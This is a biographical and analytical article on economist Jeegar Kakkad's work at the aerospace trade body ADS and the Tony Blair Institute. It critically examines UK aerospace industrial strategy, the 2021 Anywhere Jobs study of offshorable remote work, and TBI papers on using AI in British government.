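# Jeegar Kakkad: a career in industrial, innovation and AI policy

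## Education, early posts and work for the aerospace industry

Jeegar Kakkad is an economist and policy researcher whose subjects have been British industrial policy, remote work and the use of AI in government. The documented career runs through two employers:

- From autumn 2016 at the latest until at least July 2019: Chief Economist and Director of Policy at ADS, the trade association for the UK's aerospace, defence, security and space companies.
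- By 2021: the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI), where Kakkad worked on a 2021 report about jobs that people can do from anywhere and a 2024 paper on AI in government.

The ADS dates are those of Kakkad's first and last dated public appearances under that title. Neither ADS nor the trade press that quoted Kakkad said when the job began or ended, or gave any details of Kakkad's education or earlier employers.

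The two employers do different work and are funded differently. Companies in an industry pay subscriptions to a trade association, whose staff collect figures on the industry, lobby ministers and answer the press on the members' behalf. A policy institute, or think tank, publishes research and proposals for governments, usually with money from donors, foundations or clients. TBI is a not-for-profit organisation founded by Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007. It publishes policy research and advises governments, and is funded by donations and its advisory work. An institute's donors can have their own interests, but a trade association exists to advance its members' interests, which is worth remembering when reading ADS's figures.

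### The post at ADS

Paul Everitt, then chief executive of ADS, described it to a UK Parliament committee as the national trade association for the aerospace, defence, security and space industries. ADS had more than 900 member companies at the time of KPMG's *The UK Aerospace, Defence, Security and Space Industry and the EU* (2015). An undated notice from UKARC, a group of universities that do aerospace research, gives a figure of more than 1,100. ADS canvassed its members for the KPMG report, a year before the UK voted to leave the EU, and they overwhelmingly said that EU membership was good for business.

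The earliest article to show Kakkad in the post is an undated one on the ADS website about a Telegraph piece on the strengths of British aerospace. It mentions Greg Clark's appointment as Business Secretary "in the summer", which places it in autumn 2016.

The title combined two jobs. Kakkad's work as an economist probably resembled the public work of Aimie Stone, ADS's more recent chief economist, who interprets counts of aircraft orders and deliveries. When manufacturers delivered 1,411 aircraft in 2025, for instance, Stone compared the total with the 1,340 in ADS's "high-growth" scenario. Kakkad used the same kind of figures, but also argued for government policy and explained customs forms, safety certification and suppliers' finances to reporters.

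### Industrial strategy and the Aerospace Growth Partnership

In 2016 Kakkad defended industrial strategy, in which governments deliberately strengthen chosen industries, for example by sharing the cost of their research. Economists have long objected that officials choose badly and that companies will pay for worthwhile research without help. Britain's answer in aerospace was the Aerospace Growth Partnership (AGP), through which government and industry agree on priorities for the sector. Most of the research money goes through a separate body, the Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), which invests in selected technologies.

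The Aerospace Technology Institute's *The Economic Impact of UK Aerospace Industrial Strategy* (2017) gives the fullest account of the arrangement. The government committed £150 million a year from 2013 to 2026, or £1.95 billion in all, and industry matched this, bringing the total to £3.9 billion. Other programmes trained suppliers to compete on cost and quality, supported apprentices and graduates, and ran export campaigns.

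The ATI justifies public funding by citing two market failures. First, research can take 15 years to reach an aircraft, and private lenders are reluctant to fund anything so slow and risky. Second, much of the benefit goes to other firms that adopt the new techniques without paying for the research (economists call these gains spillovers), so a company that considers only its own return will spend too little. The ATI estimated that each £100 million invested adds £20 million a year to aerospace and £60 million a year to the rest of the economy.

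Britain had the second-largest aerospace sector in the world, with a turnover of £31 billion. In the ADS article, Kakkad argued that "the only way" to keep that position was "to invest in technology", because technology holds down costs. As evidence, Kakkad pointed to a 40 per cent rise in world aircraft production, which British plants had met without 40 per cent more staff or factory space.

Kakkad also argued that the engine and wing factories were long-term investments that no company could move overnight. Subsidy can still matter even if the factories stay, because manufacturers rarely launch a new aircraft. A supplier without a proven technology when a manufacturer is choosing can lose a decade or more of work, as the ATI pointed out, even while its existing factory stays busy. On this view, the public money is meant to win work on the next aircraft, and whether it succeeds will be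 clear only years later.

### The productivity claim

In its summary of the 2016 Telegraph article, ADS reported that productivity (the value of output per worker or per hour worked) had risen by 30 per cent in UK aerospace, against 2 per cent in the wider economy, and that the Telegraph credited the deliberate approach taken through the AGP. ADS gave no start or end year for the comparison and no source for the calculation. In 2018 ADS said that the AGP and the ATI had helped raise the sector's productivity by 49 per cent since 2012.

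Ministers accepted this general account. Clark called the AGP "an exemplar of successful engagement between industry and government", and the government's 2017 consultation paper on industrial strategy presented aerospace as an example to follow. ADS was not a neutral judge, since its members receive the research money. It is also involved in the partnership itself. MTDCNC's *Can the aerospace supply chain keep pace with demand* quotes an ADS director whose job title includes the AGP.

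Even if the 30 per cent figure is right, the policy may not have caused the rise. Airlines were buying aircraft at a record rate, and a factory with a full order book produces more per worker whether or not the state pays for research. Another report from ADS put the growth in UK aerospace output since 2011 at 39 per cent, almost the same as the 40 per cent rise in world production that Kakkad cited. If the two figures cover roughly the same years, British plants only kept pace with their rivals. Over a longer period they had lost ground, with the UK's share of the world market falling from about 17 per cent to around 12 per cent in the 15 years or so to 2017, according to the Aerospace Technology Institute.

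Timing is another difficulty. In October 2017, a year after the ADS article, the ATI wrote that it was "too soon to identify significant impacts from these investments", because most of the technologies it supported would reach the market around 2025. Research that manufacturers had not yet used in aircraft can have done little for output per worker in 2016. The supplier training programmes could have worked faster, as could the investor confidence created by a long funding commitment. The ATI's examples of that confidence include a £150 million Rolls-Royce investment and a new Boeing supplier site, but both date from 2017, so they cannot explain an earlier rise.

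### The ATI's projection

The ATI tried to estimate the strategy's value using an economic model it had developed with Fathom Consulting. It projected the sector to 2035 under two scenarios. In the first, the government maintains its existing support. In the second, the government has not directly funded aerospace research since 2013, there has been no programme for suppliers, and foreign competitors shut British firms out of important contracts.

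| | Around 2015 | 2035, support continues | 2035, no strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added by UK aerospace, in real terms | £9 billion | just over £14 billion | about £6.5 billion |
| Share of world market | 12% | 13.5% | 6% |
| Jobs, including suppliers | 225,000 | nearly 270,000 | 175,000 |
| Productivity growth per year | | 1.4% | −0.4% |

The ATI used the difference between the scenarios to calculate a return of £114 billion over 20 years, split equally between aerospace and other industries, and 95,000 extra jobs. The return is more than 50 times the £1.95 billion of public spending.

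These projections come from a body whose budget depends on the policy, in a paper that ends with a call for more of it. Their size also depends heavily on the second scenario. About 50,000 of the 95,000 jobs already existed, and the ATI counts them as gains because its model assumes they would disappear without the strategy. They might well have disappeared, given how few chances a supplier gets, but the ATI assumed the loss of contracts without testing it. If companies would have paid for half of the research themselves, the return would be much smaller.

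The model is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 claim. The ATI expected productivity to grow by 1.4 per cent a year with full support, and at that rate a 30 per cent rise takes nearly two decades. ADS reported the same gain after only a few years of the partnership. The most likely explanation is that the order boom caused much of it.

Later figures support part of the projection. According to ADS figures cited by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body, aerospace added £13.6 billion to the economy in 2024, 49 per cent more than in 2014. The ATI had also expected employment to grow, but the sector employed only around 100,000 people, compared with the 120,000 that ADS had counted in the Brexit years. The comparison is rough because a pandemic and a period of high inflation came in between.

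### Evidence from outside the industry

Researchers with no stake in aerospace have studied more broadly what happens to firms that receive public money for research. Turner, Roper and Hewitt-Dundas (2020) reviewed such studies and found mixed results. In Italy and Finland, supported firms grew faster in employment and assets, but there was little evidence that they became more efficient. A Korean study did find gains in efficiency. It used a difference-in-difference method, which compares the change in supported firms with the change in similar firms that received no support, and so removes the effect of a boom that lifts both groups. ADS's comparison with the whole British economy cannot remove the effect of a surge in aircraft orders, because the rest of the economy did not have one.

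None of those studies is about aerospace, where a few very large companies dominate and results take unusually long. But they do suggest that Kakkad's case was stronger as an argument about keeping investment and jobs in Britain than as an explanation of the jump in productivity.

British governments have kept backing the sector regardless. The 2025 industrial strategy named aerospace a "frontier industry", and ADS welcomed what it called a "more muscular approach".

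### Brexit and the politics of aerospace

By 2019 Kakkad was describing an industry in trouble, although the research funding had not stopped. In *Chain Reaction*, an article in the April/May 2019 issue of APEX's airline industry magazine, he said that global deliveries by Airbus, Boeing and others were up 8 per cent, while UK output for 2018 looked "pretty flat". Everitt gave a similar account that June in FlightGlobal's *ADS Brexit uncertainty hampers UK aerospace growth*. He said that demand at British suppliers had fallen in both 2017 and 2018, and that customers had not invited them to bid for new civil work in the months before the planned Brexit date of 29 March. ADS blamed uncertainty over Brexit. If that is right, a change in trading prospects could outweigh the strategy's effects within two or three years, which is another reason to be careful about crediting the strategy with the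 good years.

Kakkad expected stagnation before job losses. He thought wing and engine production would stay where it was, in line with the 2016 argument that the factories were immovable. But companies would stop investing in British sites and stop placing contracts with British suppliers, and the sites would slowly become less competitive.

Some of the damage would come from paperwork. A company importing from the EU filled in four or five data fields online. Without a deal, Kakkad said, it would have to complete 54 fields 12 times for a single shipment. Large manufacturers could stockpile parts in case of border delays, but small suppliers lacked the cash.

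Gerald Howarth, a former Conservative minister who supported Brexit, pointed out that Boeing had just opened a factory in Sheffield and would ship its parts six times as far as Airbus shipped wings from Britain to France or Germany. He asked why Airbus could not manage if Boeing could. Kakkad replied that Boeing was growing from almost nothing in Britain. The Sheffield factory employed 52 people, while Airbus had 14,000 British employees. Boeing also answered to the American safety regulator, so it needed British and American officials to recognise each other's certificates and had less to lose from a break with the European system.

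Kakkad told APEX that ADS saw no natural opportunities in Brexit, but did not rule out that something stronger might come of it if Britain made itself attractive to investors. Kakkad thought that electric aircraft and flying taxis were worth pursuing, but that the country should have been doing that anyway.

That summer, on a trip to the United States, Kakkad discussed the politics of the aerospace industry with Richard Aboulafia, an aviation consultant who often comments on the industry in the American press. The conversation became ADS's *The Politicisation of Aerospace*. Aboulafia posted a link to it on 24 July 2019, the last date on which Kakkad appears as ADS's Chief Economist and Director of Policy.

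## Research on remote work at the Tony Blair Institute

Kakkad joined TBI between July 2019, the latest dated record of the ADS post, and June 2021. No closer date is public. *Jobs that can be done anywhere may end up overseas*, a TechTarget news article from June 2021, gives Kakkad's title as "head of productivity and innovation". The fuller title, Head of Productivity & Innovation Policy, appears in *Anywhere Jobs* (2022), the notice for a webinar that Kakkad gave in October 2022 for the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence (ESCoE), a British research centre.

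At ADS, Kakkad had argued that companies could not easily move aircraft factories out of Britain. The best-documented project of his early years at the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) was about office work, which is not tied to a factory. Millions of office workers had done their jobs from home during the pandemic, and TBI asked whether employers would conclude that people in cheaper countries could do those jobs too. *Remote Working Is Here to Stay*, a TBI commentary from March 2021, had already warned that large companies might keep a core of staff for meetings and decisions and send the rest of the work to online platforms or abroad.

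The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) published the full study, *Anywhere Jobs: Reshaping the Geography of Work*, on 16 June 2021. TechTarget called Kakkad its lead author, and the co-authors were Christina Palmou, David Britto and James Browne. According to ESCoE's *Christina Palmou*, Palmou was a senior economist at TBI who worked on atypical work, workers' rights and net zero. She had also been a senior econometrician at Oxford Economics, and later began doctoral research with the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In July, Kakkad, Palmou and colleagues summarised the findings for other economists in VoxEU's *Anywhere jobs and the future of work*.

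### What counts as an Anywhere Job

TBI defined an Anywhere Job as a non-routine, knowledge-based job that someone can do fully remotely, and so from any country. Programmers, accountants, graphic designers and insurance underwriters are typical. TBI gave these jobs three characteristics:

- Limited physical activity: most of the tasks happen on a computer and call for technical, specialist or creative knowledge.
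- Limited responsibility: the worker makes decisions two or three times a month at most, and they have little direct commercial effect on the business.
- Asynchronous and detailed tasks: the work needs close attention, but rarely has to happen in the same place or time zone as the rest of the business.

A job needs only one of the three features to fit the description. TBI first used a model to find occupations that could move, and only then looked for what they had in common.

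Economists had tended to divide work into routine "execution" jobs, which machines or foreign workers could take over, and creative "exploration" jobs, which were safe. TBI placed Anywhere Jobs between the two, as skilled work on the edge of a company's main business. It expected competition for these jobs to come from people abroad. The report appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, when TBI still assumed that non-routine work was hard to automate.

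In the foreword, Tony Blair used a looser definition that included jobs people can do "principally remotely". The difference matters because someone who has to be in the office once or twice a week must live within commuting distance.

### From American job surveys to British jobs

The method starts from a pandemic study, *Business disruptions from social distancing* (Koren and Pető, 2020), which estimated which American industries would lose most from home working. It used O*NET, a US database of the tasks and activities in more than 800 occupations. Workers surveyed for O*NET rate how important each activity is to their job, usually on a five-point scale, and researchers convert the average rating linearly to a score from 0 ("not important at all") to 100 ("extremely important").

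Koren and Pető sorted the obstacles to home working into teamwork, contact with customers and physical presence. They averaged five activity scores for each. They classed an occupation as hard to do from home if one of those averages exceeded 62.5 and its working conditions also suggested difficulty, for instance because workers met face to face several times a week.

TBI wanted to know which jobs could leave the country, which is a different question, so the team built its own model:

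1. They read O*NET's job descriptions and marked by hand whether each occupation could in principle move abroad.
2. They searched more than 100 O*NET measures for those that best predicted their own marks. Kakkad's slides for ESCoE describe an initial list that combined Koren and Pető's measures with the results of a LASSO regression, a technique that discards variables which add little to a prediction. The final model had 18 measures.
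3. They set a cut-off for each measure. A single score above its cut-off was enough to rule an occupation out.
4. They matched the American occupations to British ones through official conversion tables. Where one British occupation covered several American ones, they averaged the scores. Nine British occupations had no match, and the team gave each of them the score of its nearest equivalent.
5. They counted the people in the remaining occupations in the ONS's Labour Force Survey for April 2019 to April 2020, a period chosen to avoid most of the pandemic's disruption.

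The single-score rule was the main departure from Koren and Pető. Suppose an occupation scores 95 for operating machinery and 20 for each of four other physical tasks. Its average is 35, well below 62.5, so under the averaging method it has no physical obstacle to home working. But nobody can operate the machine from another country, and under TBI's rule the score of 95 is enough to rule out remote work.

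TBI classified accountants, for example, as holding Anywhere Jobs. They score highly on analysing data and checking compliance with standards, neither of which ties a person to a place. The profile of accountants and auditors on O*NET OnLine also lists activities of the kind that TBI associated with jobs that stay, such as negotiating, coaching colleagues and directing subordinates. Given the classification, however, none of the 18 scores can have passed TBI's cut-off. The team then found the matching British occupation and counted everyone in it, because TBI treated each occupation as wholly movable or wholly fixed. The count therefore includes any accountants who spend their days on the more physical tasks in the O*NET profile, such as inspecting cash or auditing on a client's premises.

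The model is less objective than it looks, since the team chose the 18 measures for their ability to reproduce its own judgements. TBI also published a single total with no range. Blinder (2007) had the same difficulty and handled it more openly in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, which ranked American occupations by how easily the work could move and estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of jobs were or would become potentially offshorable within a decade or two. Because the ranking was subjective, Blinder also provided an entirely objective ranking and another person's independent ranking for comparison.

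The number of Anywhere Jobs also depends on the cut-offs. Kakkad's slides give a starting value of 75, compared with Koren and Pető's 62.5, and a higher cut-off rules out fewer occupations. The team later adjusted the values one by one. However, the model may also miss some Anywhere Jobs. TBI pointed out that only about a fifth of the O*NET scores came from 2020 surveys, so most workers had rated the importance of meeting in person before they had tried doing without it.

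### Who holds these jobs

TBI counted 5.9 million Anywhere Jobs, or 18 per cent of all UK jobs. Professional occupations made up 36 per cent of them, technical occupations 30 per cent and administrative ones 24 per cent. By sector, 1.7 million were in finance, research and real estate, 1.1 million in transport and communication, and 0.8 million in manufacturing, including engineers and marketing staff.

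| Group | Share in an Anywhere Job |
|---|---|
| All UK workers | 18% |
| Men | 19% |
| Women | 17% |
| Workers aged 25–34 | 21% |
| Older workers | 16% |
| Graduates | 20% |
| Computer programming and consultancy | 66% |
| Insurance and pension funding | 57% |
| Telecommunications | 56% |
| Postal and courier work | 51% |

TBI stressed that globalisation now threatened educated, well-paid people, after decades in which it had mostly hurt factory and clerical workers. Its figures support a milder version of this claim. Graduates were only slightly more exposed than everyone else, and just under half of the people in Anywhere Jobs had a degree. Their median pay was £544 a week, 24 per cent more than the £438 in other jobs. But £544 a week is only about £28,000 a year, far below the £60,000 that TBI quoted for a chartered accountant. The median is probably this low because Anywhere Jobs include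 many secretaries, clerks and assistants.

London had 21 per cent of Anywhere Jobs and the South East 14 per cent, which leaves nearly two-thirds elsewhere. The Tony Blair Institute also published maps showing where the jobs were by local authority. In places such as Liverpool, Stockport and Birmingham, between 18 and 27 per cent of workers had an Anywhere Job.

The figure for postal and courier work is hard to believe, because it means that about 171,000 people in an industry that delivers letters and parcels could do their jobs from abroad. TBI did not explain it. The most likely cause is the conversion to British occupations, where averaging can hide a physical task, as it does in Koren and Pető's method. These jobs are only 3 per cent of the total, but other occupations could contain similar, less obvious errors.

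### Why a movable job may stay

The 5.9 million jobs could move abroad, but TBI wrote that there was "nothing inevitable" about it. To illustrate this, the team imagined two financial controllers, one at an engineering company in Doncaster and the other at a global reinsurer in central London. Both have an Anywhere Job, but the reinsurer is far more likely to move the job abroad because it already has offices and staff in other countries.

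After talking to businesses and workers, TBI listed five influences on that decision: support for remote workers, access to skills, the company's approach to productivity, its ties to a community, and competitive pressure. Each can work in either direction. For example, good childcare and broadband help to keep a job in Britain, while a shortage of skilled staff pushes it abroad. TBI did not measure these influences, so the report contains no estimate of how many jobs would leave.

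The paper's wording was less careful than its method. TBI described the jobs as "at risk" and compared them with manufacturing, where employment fell from 7.9 million in 1971 to 2.6 million in 2021. It thought an equally profound change could reach office work within five to ten years. Newspapers repeated the alarming claims. Haine reported in *UK home-working boom puts 6 million white-collar jobs at risk* that one in five UK jobs could go to other countries, and 18 per cent of the workforce was described in a photo caption as "under threat of job loss".

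Kakkad told TechTarget that the danger applied to the United States too, but that the country's "vast size" and regional wage gaps gave it "a bit of a cushion". An American company can find cheaper staff without going abroad. The median developer wage was nearly $120,000 in Los Angeles and $88,500 in Montgomery, Alabama. Even so, Kakkad warned that coding centres in countries such as Bangladesh and Ukraine saw mass remote working as an opportunity to win business.

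Peter Bendor-Samuel, who runs the outsourcing research firm Everest Group, agreed in the same article that a new wave of offshoring had begun, but doubted that it would last. He said that a shortage of IT and engineering staff was driving it, and that companies would find that the higher productivity of people nearby, or at least in the same time zone, far outweighed the savings on wages. This contradicts TBI's claim that the work rarely needs a shared place or time zone. If he is right, programming is less of an Anywhere Job than the model implies.

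TBI's *Why Remote Working in the Pandemic Has Been a Drag on Productivity* (2021) gave some evidence for this view. During the second long lockdown, one in three businesses believed that home working had made their staff less productive, and only 9 per cent saw an improvement. TBI attributed part of the decline to closed schools and low morale, which would pass. But it also thought that companies were using up the trust and informal knowledge that colleagues had built in person, and a team that has never met starts with little of either.

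The objection is weaker for Britain than for the United States. Bendor-Samuel conceded that sharing a time zone might be enough, and Portugal keeps the same time as Britain, while Poland is only an hour ahead. A British employer can therefore look for lower wages in those countries without giving up shared working hours.

### Proposals, and the hope for poorer regions

TBI wanted the government to hold on to Anywhere Jobs and attract more from abroad. Its proposals fall into three groups.

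The first was infrastructure for remote workers, including childcare, transport, fast broadband, and housing with room to work. TBI noted that childcare cost between 17 and 28 per cent of household income in the UK, among the highest shares in the OECD group of mostly rich countries. The second was training in interpersonal skills, since wages had grown fastest in jobs that combine social and technical ability. The third was a new "social contract" for people who change jobs more often, with more generous social insurance, better enforcement of employment law, and more bargaining power for people who work through online platforms.

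These proposals were broader than the intervention Kakkad had defended at ADS, which put public money into research for a single industry. They are also harder to assess, because TBI did not cost them or estimate how many jobs they would keep. Better childcare makes remote work in Britain easier, but it does not close the wage gap that gives employers a reason to hire abroad.

TBI also hoped Anywhere Jobs would help with "levelling up", the government's aim of narrowing the gap between London and poorer regions. Programmers and accountants could stay in their home towns and earn more than local employers offered, while companies would still pay less than in London.

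Evidence from online freelancing counts against this. Bruegel's *The ‘anywhere’ jobs are not everywhere* (2022) drew on 1.8 million projects on freelance platforms between 2013 and 2020. In the rich countries of the OECD, people in the capital region were 3.3 times as likely to do this work as people elsewhere in the country. Freelancers in capitals also earned 24 per cent more, so employers were not simply choosing the cheapest region. Stephany (2023), in *The Anywhere Jobs are Nowhere Near*, made the same argument from the same data in nearly the same words, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence.

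That evidence does little to weaken the warning about offshoring. Between countries, work did go where wages were lower, with clients in North America, Western Europe and Australia hiring people in Eastern Europe, South Asia and the Philippines. The data also stop in 2020 and cover short freelance projects, which may be a poor guide to where a salaried employee would choose to live. Some rural areas did win online work, but most of them were close to large cities and had good internet connections and a skilled workforce. This fits TBI's argument that infrastructure and training come first, but it also suggests that remote towns with neither are less likely to benefit.

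### What happened to the jobs

Remote work has lasted, as TBI expected. Five years after the pandemic began, around 40 per cent of workers still worked remotely at least part of the time, according to ISER's *Worker productivity during COVID-19 and adaptation to working from home*. ONS time diaries up to March 2025, used in ESCoE's *The changing nature of work* (2026), show that remote workers spend over an hour a day less commuting than people who work on site, which helps to explain why people like remote work.

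Neither source measures whether British jobs have moved abroad. The 40 per cent includes people who split the week between home and office, and an employer who wants staff in the office for part of the week cannot hire them abroad. The more remote work is hybrid, the fewer jobs meet TBI's condition that they can be done fully remotely.

The closest thing to a test of such predictions comes from the United States. EIG's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* looked back at the jobs that Blinder and others had considered easiest to offshore. Those jobs were not linked to greater job losses, but they were increasingly linked to remote work. EIG concluded that Blinder had been right about the technology but wrong to focus on offshoring. The finding is a reason to be cautious about treating TBI's figure of 5.9 million as a forecast. It doesn't settle whether such predictions hold for Britain, because American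 employers had cheaper regions at home, as Kakkad had told TechTarget.

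## Innovation policy and AI in government

Kakkad was Head of Productivity & Innovation Policy in October 2022, according to the latest dated source that gives a job title. Kakkad's work then moved from productivity towards science, technology and AI. Kakkad worked on three papers on these subjects between February 2023 and May 2024, but their credits do not include job titles or show who wrote which part.

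Benedict Macon-Cooney worked on all three. He is TBI's Chief Policy Strategist, responsible for everything it publishes on policy, according to a speaker biography from edie. He started out as a Treasury economist, working on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, and later worked in the office of Rwanda's president.

Macon-Cooney also led *A New National Purpose*, a series of reports that Tony Blair publishes jointly with William Hague, who led the Conservative opposition when Blair was prime minister. Hague's *Publications* page lists seven reports. Kakkad worked on at least two, the first (on innovation) and the third (on biotechnology). The second, *A New National Purpose* (2023) by Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, is the one about AI, and it does not list Kakkad as an author or contributor.

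TBI's web page for the first report names only Blair and Hague. The evidence for Kakkad's involvement is *S&T*, a blog post announcing the report, in which co-author James Phillips listed Kakkad and Macon-Cooney among the team.

In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) wanted the British government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems", meaning systems under national control that could support many public services. This would take far more computing power than Britain had. British machines supplied 1.3 per cent of the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, less than Finland's or Italy's. Blair and Hague argued that scattered university groups could not keep up with the leading companies without shared engineers and machines, and that a state without its own experts could not oversee the technology.

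*A New National Purpose*, the January 2024 biotechnology report by Macon-Cooney, Stanley and colleagues, lists Kakkad as a contributor. It covers the organisation of research into biological design and the preparation of health data for AI.

### Industrial strategy without chosen industries

In March 2024 the Tony Blair Institute published *Accelerating the Future*, a paper on industrial strategy in the era of AI. Industrial strategy had been Kakkad's subject at ADS. The paper lists no author, but its first footnote, attached to the complaint that Britain has no strategy for creating growth, links to a social media post by Kakkad.

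TBI wanted the government to provide what every industry needs to use AI, such as computing power, data, skills and capital. This position had little in common with the case for the Aerospace Growth Partnership. TBI rejected "picking winners" and said that subsidies might do little when technology changes so fast. It also thought the state should do more than correct market failures, the grounds on which the Aerospace Technology Institute had justified its research money.

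The economic argument rests on the "productivity J-curve". When a major technology arrives, a few firms benefit while the rest lag, so productivity across the economy stalls or dips before it rises. TBI wanted policy to shorten the dip. One proposal, borrowed from Singapore, would give 100 small and medium-sized firms in each of several cities free use of AI tools and computing power for up to three months.

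TBI kept more of the older approach than it suggested. It still wanted regional clusters in sectors where Britain is strong, and cited aerospace as one example.

TBI also no longer assumed, as it had in its Anywhere Jobs report, that non-routine office work was hard to automate. It now cited an estimate that AI could automate or assist with up to 49 per cent of work tasks.

### A new model of government

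Kakkad's last dated credit is on the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI*, published on 20 May 2024. The institute wrote it with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. The paper lists Kakkad and Macon-Cooney among its 11 contributors. Blair and Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, signed the foreword.

TBI and Faculty start from what they call a "doom loop". Public services depend on labour, so they become more expensive as wages rise. Governments respond by holding down pay and delaying investment, which drives good staff away. Backlogs grow, and the remaining staff come under more pressure. TBI and Faculty thought AI could break the loop by taking over repetitive work, and they described three systems that could exist by 2030.

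The first is a digital public assistant for every citizen. It would check in the background which benefits and services a person qualifies for and offer them already approved, which would eliminate most forms. It would also explain decisions and help people challenge them.

Civil servants would have a Multidisciplinary AI Support Team, a platform of AI tools that sorts cases, retrieves information and drafts replies. Ministers and their advisers would have a National Policy Twin, a computer model combining data from across government. They could use it to compare hundreds of versions of a policy, instead of the four or five that officials compare now.

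The proposal with the most direct consequences for citizens is "earned autonomy", the procedure for deciding how far to trust an AI system with casework:

1. As a "shadow", the system reaches its own decision on each case while an official decides independently. The official can compare the two and correct the system.
2. As a "helper", it proposes a decision with a summary and an explanation, and an official approves it or sends it for review.
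3. As a "co-worker", it decides most cases alone. Officials check a random 10 per cent.

Starting with the shadow stage is sensible because mistakes there do no harm. But the system learns from past decisions, and the test is largely whether its decisions match those of officials. If a department has wrongly refused a certain kind of claim for years, a system that does the same will look accurate. TBI and Faculty wanted other models to check for bias, which may catch some of these errors.

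The last stage is also hard to reconcile with their rule that every decision should have a named, accountable official. When officials check one case in ten, that person will be accountable for many decisions that nobody has read. Citizens could opt out of automated decisions but would face different, presumably longer, waiting times.

### Who would build it

TBI and Faculty addressed their recommendations to whichever party won the coming general election. They wanted an "AI Mission Control" in the prime minister's office, formed from two existing teams, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. The chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, would become responsible for digital policy, so that departments asking for money would have to include plans for AI.

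Another measure would raise pay for AI specialists to at least 75 per cent of the private-sector rate. A "Bezos mandate", named after Amazon's founder, would require every department to give other departments a documented and secure way to use its data.

On state-owned AI, TBI had become more selective since the 2023 report. It now thought that building large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, was uneconomical for governments in most cases. It proposed three routes:

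- **CrownIntel**, a model for national security, which the government would train from scratch with trusted partners and then refine on secret data. TBI put the cost at up to £50 million, plus £5 million a year.
- **ChatGB**, a legal adviser for officials. The government would take an existing model and train it further on legislation and parliamentary records, for about £2.5 million.
- Hundreds or thousands of smaller tools, which departments would build or buy using commercial models.

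TBI wanted the government to buy its own chips for secure work such as CrownIntel and rent the rest of its computing power from large cloud companies, with each department choosing its supplier. It also wanted the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for researchers, to reach 30,000 specialised chips as soon as possible.

### The £40 billion estimate

The claim that AI could save the British state £40 billion a year comes from a short calculation. Public-sector staff outside local government cost £176.2 billion in 2022/23. The Central Digital and Data Office had estimated that AI could automate about a third of tasks. TBI assumed that those tasks made up a third of the pay bill, or about £58 billion a year.

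Departments could not achieve this at once, so TBI phased in the gains from 2025 to 2029 and adjusted for inflation. That gave £199.7 billion over five years, or £40 billion a year. The £40 billion is the figure before costs, although TBI described it as the figure after them. Subtracting TBI's estimate of £9.2 billion in costs leaves £190.5 billion, or about £38 billion a year.

| Cost over five years, at the top of TBI's range | £ million |
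|---|---|
| Linking data and building tools | 3,750 |
| Salaries of AI specialists | 607 |
| CrownIntel | 70 |
| ChatGB | 2.5 |
| Computing power | about 4,700 |
| Total, as TBI rounds it | 9,200 |

TBI's upper estimate of the implementation cost, £3.75 billion, is too low. TBI expected the data work to cost between £1.25 billion and £2.5 billion, and to make up between 50 and 75 per cent of the implementation cost. If £2.5 billion is half of the total, the total is £5 billion. TBI apparently added 50 per cent to the data cost when it should have doubled it. The correction raises the five-year cost to about £10.4 billion, which is still small compared with the claimed gains.

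TBI also left out the cost of replacing old IT systems, which could be another £10 billion over five years. It argued that the replacement would pay for itself because the old systems cost £2 billion a year to maintain. The savings would cover the cost within five years only if all that maintenance spending ended immediately.

The gains are much less certain than the costs. TBI described the one-third finding in three ways: AI could "improve" up to a third of tasks, "replace" at least a third of routine tasks, or automate about a third of all tasks. Only full automation would free a third of staff time. If AI halved the time those tasks take, the annual gain would be £29 billion. The pay bill also includes NHS nurses, much of whose work is physical.

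Saving time does not automatically save money. TBI suggested that AI could spare teachers about 12 hours of overtime a week by helping with marking and lesson plans. Teachers would benefit a great deal, but the Treasury would save nothing because the overtime is unpaid.

Two other estimates in the same paper are much lower. The Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank, put the benefit of generative AI in public-sector jobs at £24 billion a year. McKinsey, a consultancy, expected government productivity to rise by 12 per cent, which would be worth about £21 billion on the same pay bill. Even £21 billion is more than ten times the annual cost, so the case for investing does not depend on the £40 billion estimate. But a finance minister who budgeted for £40 billion would be taking a large risk.

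### Clearing a backlog

TBI and Faculty applied similar reasoning to Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. They said that if AI helped staff prioritise claims and make 30 per cent more decisions, the backlog of new claims would be gone in ten months, for less than £100,000 in extra processing costs.

The figures in their footnote imply that the backlog would take longer to clear. In 2023 there were 935,000 new claims and 894,000 decisions. With 30 per cent more decisions, the backlog would shrink by about 19,000 a month. The 233,000 claims waiting at the start of that year would take just over 12 months to clear, and the 290,000 that TBI gave as the current backlog would take 15. The £100,000 covers only the fee for running each application through a commercial model, not building the tool or training staff to use it.

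TBI also suggested that the number of decisions could rise by 90 per cent, citing the National Crime Agency, where AI had helped analysts to sort referrals about serious crime. TBI described the agency's result both as a 90 per cent increase in productivity and as a 90 per cent cut in processing time. The second is a much larger gain, since staff who need a tenth of the time can handle ten times as many cases. The figure came from Faculty. The result may not carry over to disability claims, where staff have to weigh medical evidence.

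### Who gains from the advice

Faculty sells the kind of system that the paper recommends. It also supplied evidence for the paper, including the crime agency figure. One of the paper's success stories is a forecasting system that Faculty built for the NHS during the pandemic. TBI and Faculty wrote that most of the new tools would benefit from private AI companies' help, so Faculty could expect to compete for the work.

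TBI's own funding raises a similar question. The paper recommends that the government seek favourable rates from cloud companies, and it lists Oracle first among them. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is a major donor to TBI through his foundation. TBI says its donors do not determine its policy positions.

The paper discloses Faculty's role on its opening page, and the foreword states that one of its two signatories runs a technology company. Some recommendations would also limit any one supplier's power. Departments would choose their own cloud providers, the government would keep a public-sector register of AI systems, and a central team would test whether it could build smaller models itself.

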